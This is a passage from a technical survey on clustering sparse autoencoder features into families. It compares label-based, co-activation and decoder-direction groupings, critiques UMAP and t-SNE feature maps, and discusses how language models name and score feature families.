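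More often, a wrong label probably just puts one feature in the wrong family. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-5 labeled as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The feature seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles, and a sentence listing such titles activated it strongly. Clustering by the GPT-5 label would group it with grammar features instead of film features.

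A label can also be too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, labeled a Gemma-2-9B feature that fires on the programming language Dart as being about web development and programming instructions. Again, a sentence written from the label did not activate the feature. Grouping by this label would put the feature in a large family for code, far from any other Dart features with more specific labels.

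He and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their own labeling method, but they also tested 300 features in each of six layers across three models. Sentences written from Neuronpedia's default labels reached half of the feature's recorded maximum activation only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the layer. Poor labels are therefore common enough to affect many families. Removing the vaguest labels before clustering can help. The labeling pipeline in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar filter, which flags descriptions such as "things", "terms" and "context words" as suspect.

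### Similar words for different features

Stock phrases can make labels look more alike than the features are. The GPT-3.5 labels in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) often open with "phrases related to" or "words related to". If every label has the same opening, as in Concept Explorer, all the similarities should rise by about the same amount, and each feature's closest neighbors should change little. A phrase that only some labels share is a bigger problem, because it raises the similarity among those labels only.

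He et al. describe two features from Llama-3.1-8B, one that fires on HTML and CSS elements and another that fires on code for setting up and filling databases. Their decoder directions are far apart, but both Neuronpedia labels start with "Technical terms related to" and mention development.

To measure how common this is, the researchers sampled 2,000 features from the same model and took the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder cosines. They counted how many of these pairs were also in the top 10% of all pairs for label similarity. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. With Neuronpedia's default labels it was 15.9%, so features with very different directions were more likely than average to have very similar labels.

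The figure fell to 6.7% with labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 3.7% with labels from He and colleagues' own model. Their model receives the decoder direction as input, which should help it give different labels to features with distant directions. Claude wrote its labels from texts, so its result is better evidence that a stronger labeling model can remove much of the problem. Some of the remaining matches may also be correct. The lowest cosines are probably negative, and features that point in opposite directions can still belong together, as the weekdays do.

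Conversely, one feature can receive many different descriptions. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeatedly described the same GPT-2 features using different random samples of the texts that activate them. One standard labeling method gave identical descriptions 12.2% of the time, and another never did. Clustering doesn't need identical descriptions, though, because an embedding model should place two paraphrases close together.

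Irrelevant details are harder to correct for. Boggust and colleagues found a feature that fires on the number 54, but its label also mentions years, times and events. An embedding of that label would probably be too close to those of features about dates. They instead describe features in a structured language that can refer to an exact string, the forms of a word, or a category such as colors. This raised the rate of identical descriptions to 33.6%, with accuracy similar to ordinary labels. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their English labels differed, but their structured descriptions were identical, so a search for exact matches would have grouped them.

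### One description, different effects

A label that correctly describes when a feature fires may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that fired most strongly in contexts that suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a chatbot's statement that it is only an AI. They added multiples of each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and read the resulting text.

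In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing strongly along the feature's direction replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but fewer than half of the samples were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, pushing against the feature's direction produced a collective "we" voice without loss of coherence. Grouping by label would put the two features together but would not predict either effect.

The features in this comparison come from different models and the pushes had opposite signs, so it doesn't show that two features in one dictionary can share a label but differ in their effects. There are still general reasons to expect such cases. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the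 contexts in which a feature fires don't show how changing it will affect the rest of the model.

Features with different labels can also have similar effects. The Pythia-160M features for "the" and for possessives changed the model's output in almost the same way, but accurate labels would probably put them in different families. Label-based families are therefore better for finding features about a topic than for choosing features to change together.

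### Do labels and directions give the same families?

In the best available comparison, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between label similarity and decoder similarity, which means one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. The trend was much the same whether the labeling model received 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens around each feature's strongest activations, so a lack of context probably isn't the main reason the correlation is modest.

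*Position* (2025) found closer agreement between decoder cosines and text descriptions when the cosines were very high or very low. It matched the features of two separately trained SAEs by decoder cosine and had GPT-4.1 compare the descriptions in each pair. Pairs with high cosines often had nearly identical descriptions, such as two features for phrases about future events. Pairs with low cosines usually had unrelated descriptions, such as LaTeX math symbols and Go or Rust code. But the same feature can appear in both dictionaries, so this is an easier test than telling apart related features within one dictionary.

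These studies all compare pairs of features, not families. A correlation over many pairs can come largely from the difference between distant pairs and moderately close ones, while families depend on the closest pairs. A direct test would cluster the features of one dictionary by label and again by direction, then measure how well the two groupings agree, as Li and colleagues did for joint firing and directions. No published study seems to have run this test with labels.

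### Comparing the contexts themselves

Another option is to skip the labels and compare the texts on which features fire. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) associates each feature with a set of words, builds a vector for each feature from its top words, and groups the vectors with k-means. This avoids the labeling model's mistakes and stock phrases, although it still depends on word embeddings.

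*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* compares networks of the tokens around each feature's activations. The study covered 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and about 79,000 tokens of synthetic text, including code, web addresses, emails and several languages. Each network's nodes were the 30 tokens that appeared most often near the feature's stronger activations, and the researchers linked any two that appeared together at least three times.

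They compared the networks with a variant of the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a method that summarizes a network by repeatedly updating each node from its neighbors. Each node starts with a number based on how often its token appears together with the others. In each of three rounds, the node takes the weighted average of its neighbors' numbers, rounded into one of 64 bins. If h_f and h_g are the resulting counts of nodes per bin for features f and g, the similarity is

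K(f, g) = (h_f · h_g) / √((h_f · h_f)(h_g · h_g)).

The formula does not use the identities of the tokens. A feature for French prose and one for German prose could score highly because their networks have the same shape, even if they share no words. This helps explain why the families reflected the form of the text more than its subject.

The researchers sorted the features into ten clusters and labeled each feature by whether its top tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. A cluster's purity is the share of its features that belong to its most common type. The overall purity figure is an average weighted by cluster size. The other two figures are each for a single type and cover only the clusters where that type is the most common.

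| Similarity measure | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity | Symbolic purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 | 0.894 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 0.760 | 0.516 | 0.781 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.754 |

Decoder cosine scores zero for alphabetic features because symbolic features were the most common type in all ten of its clusters. Its overall purity of 0.754 is therefore the share of symbolic features in the sample, and putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would give the same score. The kernel's purity of 0.760 means that only about 12 more features match their cluster's most common type. Its alphabetic score comes from a single cluster of 161 features, of which barely half are alphabetic.

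Simply comparing how often each token appears did much better, but the test favors this method because the feature types come from the same top tokens that it compares. The test also checks only the kind of characters involved, so it can't show whether a cluster has a coherent meaning.

Removing the links from the networks eliminated the alphabetic cluster, so the links do contribute something. A check on Python code gives only weak evidence that the clusters are stable. Agreement was 0.944, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, the researchers reused the original similarities for the 2,030 features that were also active on the code instead of rebuilding the networks, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

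On the same scale, the agreement between the kernel's clusters and those based on decoder cosine was 0.002, so the broad divisions were essentially unrelated. Because there were only ten clusters, the comparison gives little information about small families.

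## Drawing families on a two-dimensional map

To browse families, researchers often draw a flat map with one dot per feature and related features near each other. Concept Explorer builds its map from feature labels, but more often the map is built from decoder directions, usually with UMAP. Bricken and colleagues published two such maps in 2023. The smaller one is interactive and shows the 4,608 features from two dictionaries, one with 512 features and the other with 4,096. The larger one adds the 16,384 features of a third dictionary.

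### How UMAP places the features

*UMAP* (2018) introduced an algorithm that first builds a network of nearest neighbors, then lays that network out in two dimensions.

UMAP builds its network by linking each feature to its k nearest neighbors. Anthropic's smaller map uses k = 15 (the n_neighbors setting) and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine. The link from feature i to neighbor j has strength pᵢⱼ, given by the same formula as in HUMAP, with the scale σᵢ set so that feature i's 15 strengths add up to about 3.9.

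With this formula, UMAP keeps the order of a feature's neighbors and the relative gaps between them, but not how close they are to the feature. For example, if the 15 neighbors of one feature have cosines from 0.90 down to 0.62 in steps of 0.02, and those of a more isolated feature have cosines from 0.30 down to 0.16 in steps of 0.01, both features get the same strengths: 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on down to 0.02.

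Feature i may count j among its neighbors without the reverse being true, so UMAP combines the two directions:

wᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ − pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ

Strengths of 0.75 and 0.4 combine to 0.85. If a link exists in only one direction, it keeps its strength. Every feature therefore has a link of strength 1 to its closest neighbor.

The layout stage begins with rough positions, which UMAP calculates from eigenvectors of the network, much as spectral clustering does. It then moves the dots in many small steps. Linked features pull on each other in proportion to the strength of the link. Each time the algorithm applies a pull, it also pushes one of the two features away from a few others that it picks at random. The steps shrink until the dots stop moving. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

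−Σ [wᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − qᵢⱼ)], with qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + αsᵢⱼ^(2β))

Here sᵢⱼ is the distance between dots i and j on the map, so qᵢⱼ is near 1 for dots that almost touch and near 0 for distant ones. The left term penalizes placing strongly linked features far apart, and the right term penalizes placing unlinked features close together.

The setting min_dist determines the constants α and β, which keep qᵢⱼ close to 1 up to that distance and let it fall beyond it, so moving linked features any closer gains little. A larger value spreads the dots out, and *UMAP* describes the choice as essentially aesthetic. Bricken and colleagues used 0.05 for the smaller map and 0.01 for the larger one, which has more than four times as many dots to fit in.

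The number of neighbors matters more. A low value brings out fine detail but loses the overall arrangement, and it can turn random variation into islands. A high value does the opposite. UMAP's default of 15 is large compared with some families. Anthropic's smaller map has only four base64 features, so each has at least 12 neighbors outside the family. No link can be stronger than 1, so links within the family contribute at most 3 of the total strength of 3.9 that UMAP requires for each feature. Even an isolated family of four would therefore be linked to unrelated features.

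An older method, t-SNE, also arranges dots so that neighbors stay close. Its link strengths follow a bell curve and add up to 1 for each feature, and a setting called perplexity serves the same purpose as n_neighbors. According to de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, the main difference is that UMAP pulls neighbors together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter. On 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, their UMAP map separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasized subtopics such as individual countries. t-SNE might therefore be the better choice for small families.

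### Neighbors on the map

Most of the evidence on what these maps preserve comes from single-cell biology, where researchers plot thousands of cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was above 0.7, which means they shared fewer than 14 cells on average. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps do more harm than good in exploring data.

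Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied with a different measurement. On their maps, too, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbors remained neighbors, but more than 90% of the time the neighbors on the map were cells of the same type. The original studies had defined those types by clustering, which could have favored the maps, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

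These results are compatible. If they carry over to dictionaries, the dots around "northern" are probably other compass features, but may well not be its closest neighbors in the original space. I expect feature maps to do somewhat worse than maps of cells, because relatedness between features often fades gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a type. Bricken and colleagues did not report how many neighbors their maps preserve, which de Bodt and colleagues recommend doing when a map is important to an argument.

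Some of the loss is unavoidable. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that, for the great majority of possible neighbor networks, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbors close and everything else apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two dimensions are too few for a large dataset with such a network.

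In GPT-2 Small's weekday group, for example, the hub fires together with each of the seven day features, which hardly ever fire with each other. If we try to draw every day less than 1 cm from the hub and at least 1 cm from every other day, only five will fit. With six or more, two of them must be within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the hub, which puts them less than 1 cm apart.

Each dot also has only one position on the map. De Bodt and colleagues point out that in maps of human genomes, a person whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one ancestry group instead of between the two. The Albert Einstein feature belongs with both the scientists and the Germans, so anyone who looks for it in only one of those groups could miss it.

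### Islands, gaps and noise

The distance between two islands is much less informative than the distance between two dots in the same island. If no links join two islands, only random pushes act between them, so the gap depends on their starting positions and on whatever else lies between them. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by how near they were to each other, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data.

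The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals. In a later review, de Bodt and colleagues, including UMAP's first author, Leland McInnes, say that these distances do not indicate the distances in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them anyway in published work.

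The size of an island is also a poor guide to how similar its features are. *Understanding UMAP* (Coenen and Pearce) calls relative cluster sizes essentially meaningless, because UMAP measures distance separately around each point. An island with more features tends to take up more room, but a loose family and a tight one with the same number of features can appear the same size.

Even a clear gap on the map does not show that two families are well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any clustered t-SNE picture could also have come from data with almost no clustering. The proof works because t-SNE's output stays the same if we multiply all the squared distances by a constant or add a constant to them.

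UMAP with the cosine metric has the same weakness. Suppose we multiply every cosine between two different features by 0.1, so that a family with cosines around 0.7 now has cosines around 0.07. All the differences in distance shrink tenfold and σᵢ shrinks with them, so every link strength, and therefore the map, stays the same. This is a worst case, because a set of features with exactly these smaller cosines generally needs about as many dimensions as there are features, far more than a real model has. But it means that a map can correctly show which features are closest to each other without showing how close they are, which one has to look up in the cosines.

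Maps are also unstable when all the points are nearly the same distance apart, as they often are in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1%, and got very different t-SNE pictures depending on the change. In another test, the picture no longer showed two clusters after they added a single point at the center of the data.

Noise can produce islands too. *UMAP* compares this to seeing constellations in the stars, and says the problem shrinks with more data. Running the algorithm several times helps expose islands that come and go, but an island that appears in every run could still be spurious. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found maps that stayed extremely stable while overfitting noise.

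UMAP doesn't always produce islands. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied it to SAEs for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells, and got "structureless point clouds". The paper attributes this to directions that are nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.0007 between pairs. That average can't be the whole explanation, because the mean would be only 0.0004 in a dictionary of 16,384 features made up of families of ten, with cosines of 0.7 inside each family and 0 elsewhere. The cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbor would be more informative. The researcher instead drew a network of features that fire together, which is sensible if the directions contain no families.

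### Why clusters should not come from the picture

De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further computation on two-dimensional maps, such as clustering the dots, because it will pick up the distortions along with the real structure. The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* warns that the method doesn't fully preserve density and can tear one cluster into several. It would also be circular to define a family by drawing a line around an island and then count that family as evidence that the island is real.

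The same page of documentation contains the best argument for the other side, a test of HDBSCAN on a standard collection of handwritten digits. After principal component analysis had compressed the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN put only 17% of them into clusters, nearly all correctly. After UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered 99% of them, and agreement with the true digits was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

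HDBSCAN can label most of a dataset as noise even when it contains clear groups, which may be part of what happened with the Gemma-2-2b dictionaries. But the digits come in ten well-separated kinds, and their correct labels were available to check the clusters against. A dictionary has no such labels, so a single family that the map split in two would look just like two families.

A compromise is to cluster in more than two dimensions and use the flat map only for display. The UMAP documentation suggests trying about ten dimensions, with more neighbors than for a plot and min_dist close to zero. de Bodt and colleagues call the results of clustering in five to ten dimensions promising but say they need more validation.

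Bricken and colleagues had already taken this approach with their ten-dimensional clustering. They used a separate one-dimensional UMAP to order the list of features and clusters beside the two-dimensional map. However, they kept 15 neighbors and set min_dist to 0.1, so some of their smallest clusters may result from noise.

### SAE Semantic Explorer

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues argue against mapping every feature, for three reasons. A dictionary has too many features for anyone to explore in full. Many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated things, so it may not make sense to display them all. And projecting thousands of dimensions onto two makes dots overlap and distorts neighborhoods. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, instead starts from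 a list of concepts and shows only the features that match it.

The team used SAEs with about 65,000 features on each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, or 1.7 million features in all. One of their two concept lists, THINGSplus, has 1,448 concepts that people sorted into 53 categories, such as mammals and food. A language model helped compile the other, which has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. The tool uses a sentence-embedding model to compare each concept's name with the features' labels on Neuronpedia. It keeps every feature whose label has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the name, a threshold the user can change.

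The tool shows the selected features in two linked views. One is an ordinary UMAP map. The other is a ball mapper graph, which groups features in the full space instead of giving each one a position in the plane. To build it, the algorithm:

1. chooses a radius, by default at the bend in the distribution of cosine distances between all pairs of features;
2. picks features as centers until every feature is within that radius of at least one center;
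3. draws one node for each center, standing for all the features in its ball;
4. links two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

If a ball contains too many features, the tool reduces the radius by a tenth at a time until no ball contains more than the maximum, which is five by default. A family like the eleven San Francisco features in Claude's largest dictionary would therefore span at least three nodes.

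In the team's main example, three features related to music albums share a node. Two of them are each other's true nearest neighbors, but the UMAP view distorts their closeness, so someone looking only at that view could easily think they are less related than they are. Another node, at the boundary between food and animals, contains features for sugar, honey and bee. An ordinary map would have to place each of these features with food, with animals, or in the gap between them.

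Sharing a node in the graph is good evidence that two features are close. If every member has a cosine of at least 0.8 with the center, any two members have a cosine of at least 0.28, which is far above chance. But when two features don't share a node, that is only weak evidence that they are far apart. For example, four features could lie on a line at positions 0, 0.9, 1.05 and 2, with balls of radius 1 centered at 0 and 2. The features at 0.9 and 1.05 are the closest pair, but they fall into different balls, and the graph doesn't link those balls because they have no feature in common.

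Paths through the graph are even harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues present one path, from computer science to mathematics, as an illustration of how the model relates the two fields. But a series of small steps can connect very different features, as in agglomerative clustering, so a path may exist between many pairs of fields.

They also compare layers on THINGSplus. The UMAP views show a dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated arrangement in the later ones. They suggest that the model first learns broad representations, then specializes, and then combines the results. This interpretation depends on comparing the gaps between clusters across separately drawn maps, which is about the least reliable use of UMAP. Their ball mapper graphs show several smaller clusters in the middle layers, where UMAP shows two.

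The selection itself depends on labels. A search for "fox" consistently returned features related to Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbor, so someone studying animals would get the wrong features. The team names the quality of automatic labels as the tool's main limitation. They present a few cases but do not count how often the two views disagree or test the tool on users.

### Whole dictionaries or chosen concepts

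A map of chosen concepts can only show what someone thought to look for. A list of everyday objects would not lead anyone to a feature for base64 strings that encode ASCII text. De Bodt and colleagues consider finding the unexpected one of the main uses of two-dimensional maps, and mention a cluster of retracted papers that turned up in a map of abstracts. Maps can also expose errors such as duplicated samples and wrong labels. The Concept Explorer map shows one such error, the mislabeled "Markers" group, although the map's makers missed it.

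Researchers can also find surprises without a whole map. Bricken and colleagues identified the ASCII feature by reading the texts on which it fired, and the Llama-3.1-8B features for uncertain measurements came from clustering. A list of clusters computed in the full space can contain the same unexpected families as a map, without the distortion. A map is faster to search, though, because a person can scan thousands of dots in a minute and stop at whatever looks odd.

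Showing only selected features makes a UMAP map easier to read correctly, mainly because there are fewer dots and the reader already knows what each is supposed to represent, but it does not by itself make the map more accurate. If the algorithm receives only the selected features, it looks for neighbors only among them. A feature whose real neighbors all failed the 0.5 threshold still gets its full set of links, but to the nearest selected features, even if they are far away. It may then appear in the middle of a family it is barely related to.

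Comparing topics across maps is risky for the same reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies UMAP to the decoder directions of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, to see whether features on similar psychological topics lie close together. It appropriately treats the maps as exploratory, but takes scattered features as a sign of stronger superposition, when the projection could also have scattered them. Comparing the average cosine similarity within each topic with the average for random pairs would test whether related features lie close together without relying on a map.

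Interactive tools can reduce these problems for either kind of map. The software in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows where a map distorts distances. SAE Semantic Explorer highlights a feature's three nearest neighbors when the user clicks on that feature. For a whole-dictionary map, listing each feature's nearest neighbors in the full space, with their cosine similarities, would let a reader check any suspicious island.

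## Having a language model name and summarize a family

A map or list of families is hard to use until each family has a name. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) had a language model name the families on one such map. They used UMAP to position the 16,384 features of a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, and colored the features by hierarchical clustering. The names make it easy to see that many features concern programming, which the team thinks reflects Gemma's training data.

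The team did not report a score for the names, so a visitor who doubts a name has to hover over the dots in that cluster and read their labels. The code clusters have outside support, because Li and colleagues found that about half of a Gemma-2-2b dictionary was most active on code and mathematics. Small or unusual families lack this support, and the accuracy of their names depends a lot on what the model read before writing them.

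### What the model reads

Giving the model only the members' labels takes the least compute. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for features of scientific abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, using GPT-4o to write one description of each family from its labels. Each label had at most eight words, so a family of seven fits in a few lines. However, a model given only labels has little chance of noticing a wrong one.

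The alternative to giving the model feature labels is to show it texts on which the family fires. Bhalla and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini randomly chosen examples from each of their clusters, then checked its descriptions by browsing the examples. This avoids errors in the labels but requires far more input. With five 200-word abstracts per feature, a family of seven features needs 7,000 words, compared with about 50 for the labels. Most of the words in the abstracts are also unrelated to why the features fired.

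A prompt in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) gives the model both passages and the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely in the output. It tells the model to treat the passages as the "gold standard" and the tokens as confirmation. The model then writes a one-sentence caption for each feature and sorts the features into clusters in a single response.

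Asking the model to form the clusters in the same response that names them is risky. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a language model grouped the items in catalogs of car equipment. On average it left 40% of a catalog's items unclustered and put 1% in more than one cluster. It also produced entries that matched nothing in the catalog, equal to 7% of the catalog's size. The fix was to attach each missing item to the cluster of its most similar neighbor and then run k-means. The same could easily happen with a long list of features, so it seems safer to form the families with a clustering algorithm and use the model only to name them. Anyone who uses a single prompt should at least check that every feature number comes back exactly once.

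### Which members and which passages

A family of 80 features is too large to show a language model in full with its texts, so the model needs a sample. The passages with the strongest activations, though an obvious choice, can be unrepresentative. For instance, the strongest examples for GPT-2 Small's weekday hub are mostly Tuesdays, although it fires on every day of the week. Pooling passages across a family adds another problem, because some features have much higher activations than others. If one feature's activations reach 60 and the others' stop at 10, every passage at the top of the list may come from that feature. Taking the same number of passages from each feature avoids this.

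In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sampled more widely to describe single neurons and features that respond to several things. They took 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a feature's activations, embedded them with a text-embedding model, and sorted them into five groups with k-means. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each group and had it describe what those excerpts had in common. The method clusters texts rather than features, but one could sample a family's passages in the same way, so that the excerpts given to the model would be more likely to include an uncommon use.

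Using more groups improved the best description of each feature, because that description covered a narrower pattern, but it made the average description worse, because coherent patterns were split up. Summarizing a family probably involves the same tradeoff between one loose description and several precise ones that each cover only part of the family.

Frequency can hide members too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* gives each feature a distribution over words and combines the features in a family as

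P(w | family) = Σ P(w | k) P(k) / Σ P(k),

where the sums run over the family's features k, and P(k) is feature k's average share of the total activation. The language model Phi-4 read the 20 most probable words and wrote names such as "Fluffy Animals" and "Delicate Plants". If one feature has a share of 0.009 and another has 0.001, the more active one supplies 90% of the result, and the other's words may never reach the top 20. The resulting name describes what usually activates the family, which isn't the same as what the family contains. One of the published names also seems a poor fit, since the paper itself describes the topic called "Containers and Packaging" as being about technical tools.

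When there is too much data to show a language model, summary statistics may work better than a sample. *LangLasso* (2026) has a language model describe clusters in tables of data. The model wrote highly accurate descriptions from summary statistics but vague ones from a subsample of rows. For a feature family, the equivalent would be a table of how often each member fires in code, dialogue, scientific papers and other kinds of text, which a model could read alongside a few passages.

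### Saying how a family differs from its neighbors

If a dictionary has 40 families of code features, "programming code" correctly names each one but doesn't distinguish them. *LangLasso* addresses this by having a language model describe how the selected cluster differs from everything else. One description contrasts an income of about 30,000 in the cluster with about 60,000 outside it. Such a description can still leave out something important. Another correctly described a cluster as parents with teenagers and higher spending, but did not mention large differences in what the customers bought.

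To label a single feature, O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated it most strongly, along with random abstracts that did not activate it, and told the model to reject any candidate topic that appeared in the random ones. This discourages very general labels such as "astronomy", but does little to distinguish a feature for spiral galaxies from one for elliptical galaxies, because few random abstracts would be about either. For families, passages from the two or three nearest families would be a better contrast than random ones.

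The instructions matter as well. A prompt in *Principia* (2026), written for clusters of genes, defines a bad summary as mostly generic biology language and forbids claims that the examples don't support. It also instructs the model to list contradictions across the members. That instruction seems worth copying for features, because a model asked only for a common theme has nowhere to mention a member that doesn't fit.

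### Names for groups of families

Large dictionaries need names at more than one level. One option is to let a member represent the group, as Concept Explorer does with its landmarks. In a hierarchy, the broad parent feature is a natural choice, though its label can be too narrow for the whole family. For example, the weekday hub is the parent of its group, but a label based on its strongest examples would be "Tuesday".

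A model can also name each level from the names on the level below. This requires little text, but each step loses detail. "Base64 strings that encode ASCII text" might become "encoded data", then "code and markup", then "technical text". Each name is accurate, but someone looking for the original feature wouldn't know to start at "technical text". The topic-model formula avoids this by using the members' words at every level, although frequent features then dominate the larger groups. A sensible compromise would be to give the model both the lower-level names and fresh passages from the bottom of the hierarchy, and to display the lower-level names under the new one.

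### One family, several summaries

The "Machine Learning" family in O'Neill and colleagues' astronomy dictionary of 9,216 features is small enough to work through. Its eight labels are:

- Deep learning
- Generative Adversarial Networks
- Transformers
- Artificial Neural Networks
- Artificial Intelligence
- Automation and Machine Learning
- Gaussian Processes
- Regression analysis

"Computational methods in astronomy" would be too broad a summary. It fits all eight features, but it also fits galaxy simulations and an astronomy feature outside this family, which the team's search tool lists as "Quantification using Bayesian and computational methods". "Neural networks for astronomical data" would be too narrow because it excludes Gaussian processes and regression, which are statistical methods for fitting curves to data. It fits the first four labels well and the next two loosely.

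A better summary would be "Machine learning in astronomy: mostly neural networks, but also Gaussian processes and regression". It begins with the theme and adds the members that a reader might not expect from it. The family's actual name, "Machine Learning", comes close, but astronomers often fit a regression line without calling it machine learning, so a person or model relying on the name could miss abstracts that activate the regression feature.

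An experiment by O'Neill and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a label with the wrong scope worsens prediction, although it tested the labels of single features. They replaced each label in this family with that of the most similar feature in a dictionary trained on computer science abstracts. They then measured how well a language model could use the new label to predict which astronomy abstracts activate the original feature. For six of the eight features, the correlation between prediction and truth changed by 0.03 or less. "Deep learning" became "CNNs and Applications", which covers only one kind of neural network, and the correlation fell by 0.17. "Automation and Machine Learning" became "Automation in computational processes", which leaves out machine learning, and the correlation fell by 0.47. Each score came from only a few abstracts, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

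### From abstracts to scored families

O'Neill and colleagues' study covers every step from building the families to scoring their descriptions. The researchers collected about 272,000 abstracts on astronomy and 153,000 on machine learning, and used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each abstract into one vector. They trained separate SAEs on the two collections, focusing on dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features. Because each vector represents a whole abstract, two features fire together if they fire for the same paper.

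GPT-4o labeled the features and GPT-4o-mini tested the labels. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini read three abstracts that activated it and three that did not, and rated how confident it was that each one activated the feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers calculated the correlation between these ratings and the actual activations, as well as the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) with recall (the share of real activations that are predicted). Only features with a correlation and an F1 score of at least 0.8 could join a family.

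To build the families, the researchers counted the abstracts on which features i and j both fire, Cᵢⱼ, and divided by fᵢ, the number on which i fires. If feature i fires on 200 abstracts and j fires on 60 of those, the result is 0.3. They dropped links below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without loops. Each remaining link points from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A family consists of a parent, which is a feature with no incoming links, and every feature reachable from it. To find smaller families inside the larger ones, the researchers removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. They treated two families as duplicates if the families shared more than 60% of their combined members.

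This score doesn't correct for chance. A feature that fires on more than 10% of all abstracts would pass the threshold with most unrelated features, and would tend to become their parent because it fires so often. Still, the families mostly have the intended shape. In five of the six dictionaries, a parent and child fired together 2.4 to 12 times as often as two children did, but in the largest computer science dictionary the ratio was only 1.2. Plots of three families showed no circles or other curved shapes, so there was no order among their members for a summary to describe.

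GPT-4o then wrote a description of each family from its labels. To test each description, the researchers sampled strongly activating abstracts evenly across the activations of the child features, and GPT-4o used the description to predict whether each test abstract would activate the family. The table gives typical values for each dictionary. Its last column is the share of features in families whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 on both measures.

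| Abstracts | Features | Family size | F1 | Correlation | In a well-described family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 41% |

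Every member of these families had a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own label, but the typical family description reached only 0.59 to 0.76. Covering several features with one description seems to lose some accuracy, as Dalili and Mahdavi also found for the groups in their dictionaries. Part of the drop may not be real, because the members had to pass a test with only six abstracts, and some of them probably passed by luck and would score lower if tested again.

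The F1 scores look better than they are. On a balanced test, where half the abstracts activate the family, a model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.73 would be only slightly better. The last column is also hard to interpret because the 0.8 filter had already excluded many features. In computer science, the median correlation for single features was between 0.65 and 0.71, so more than half of them could not join any family.

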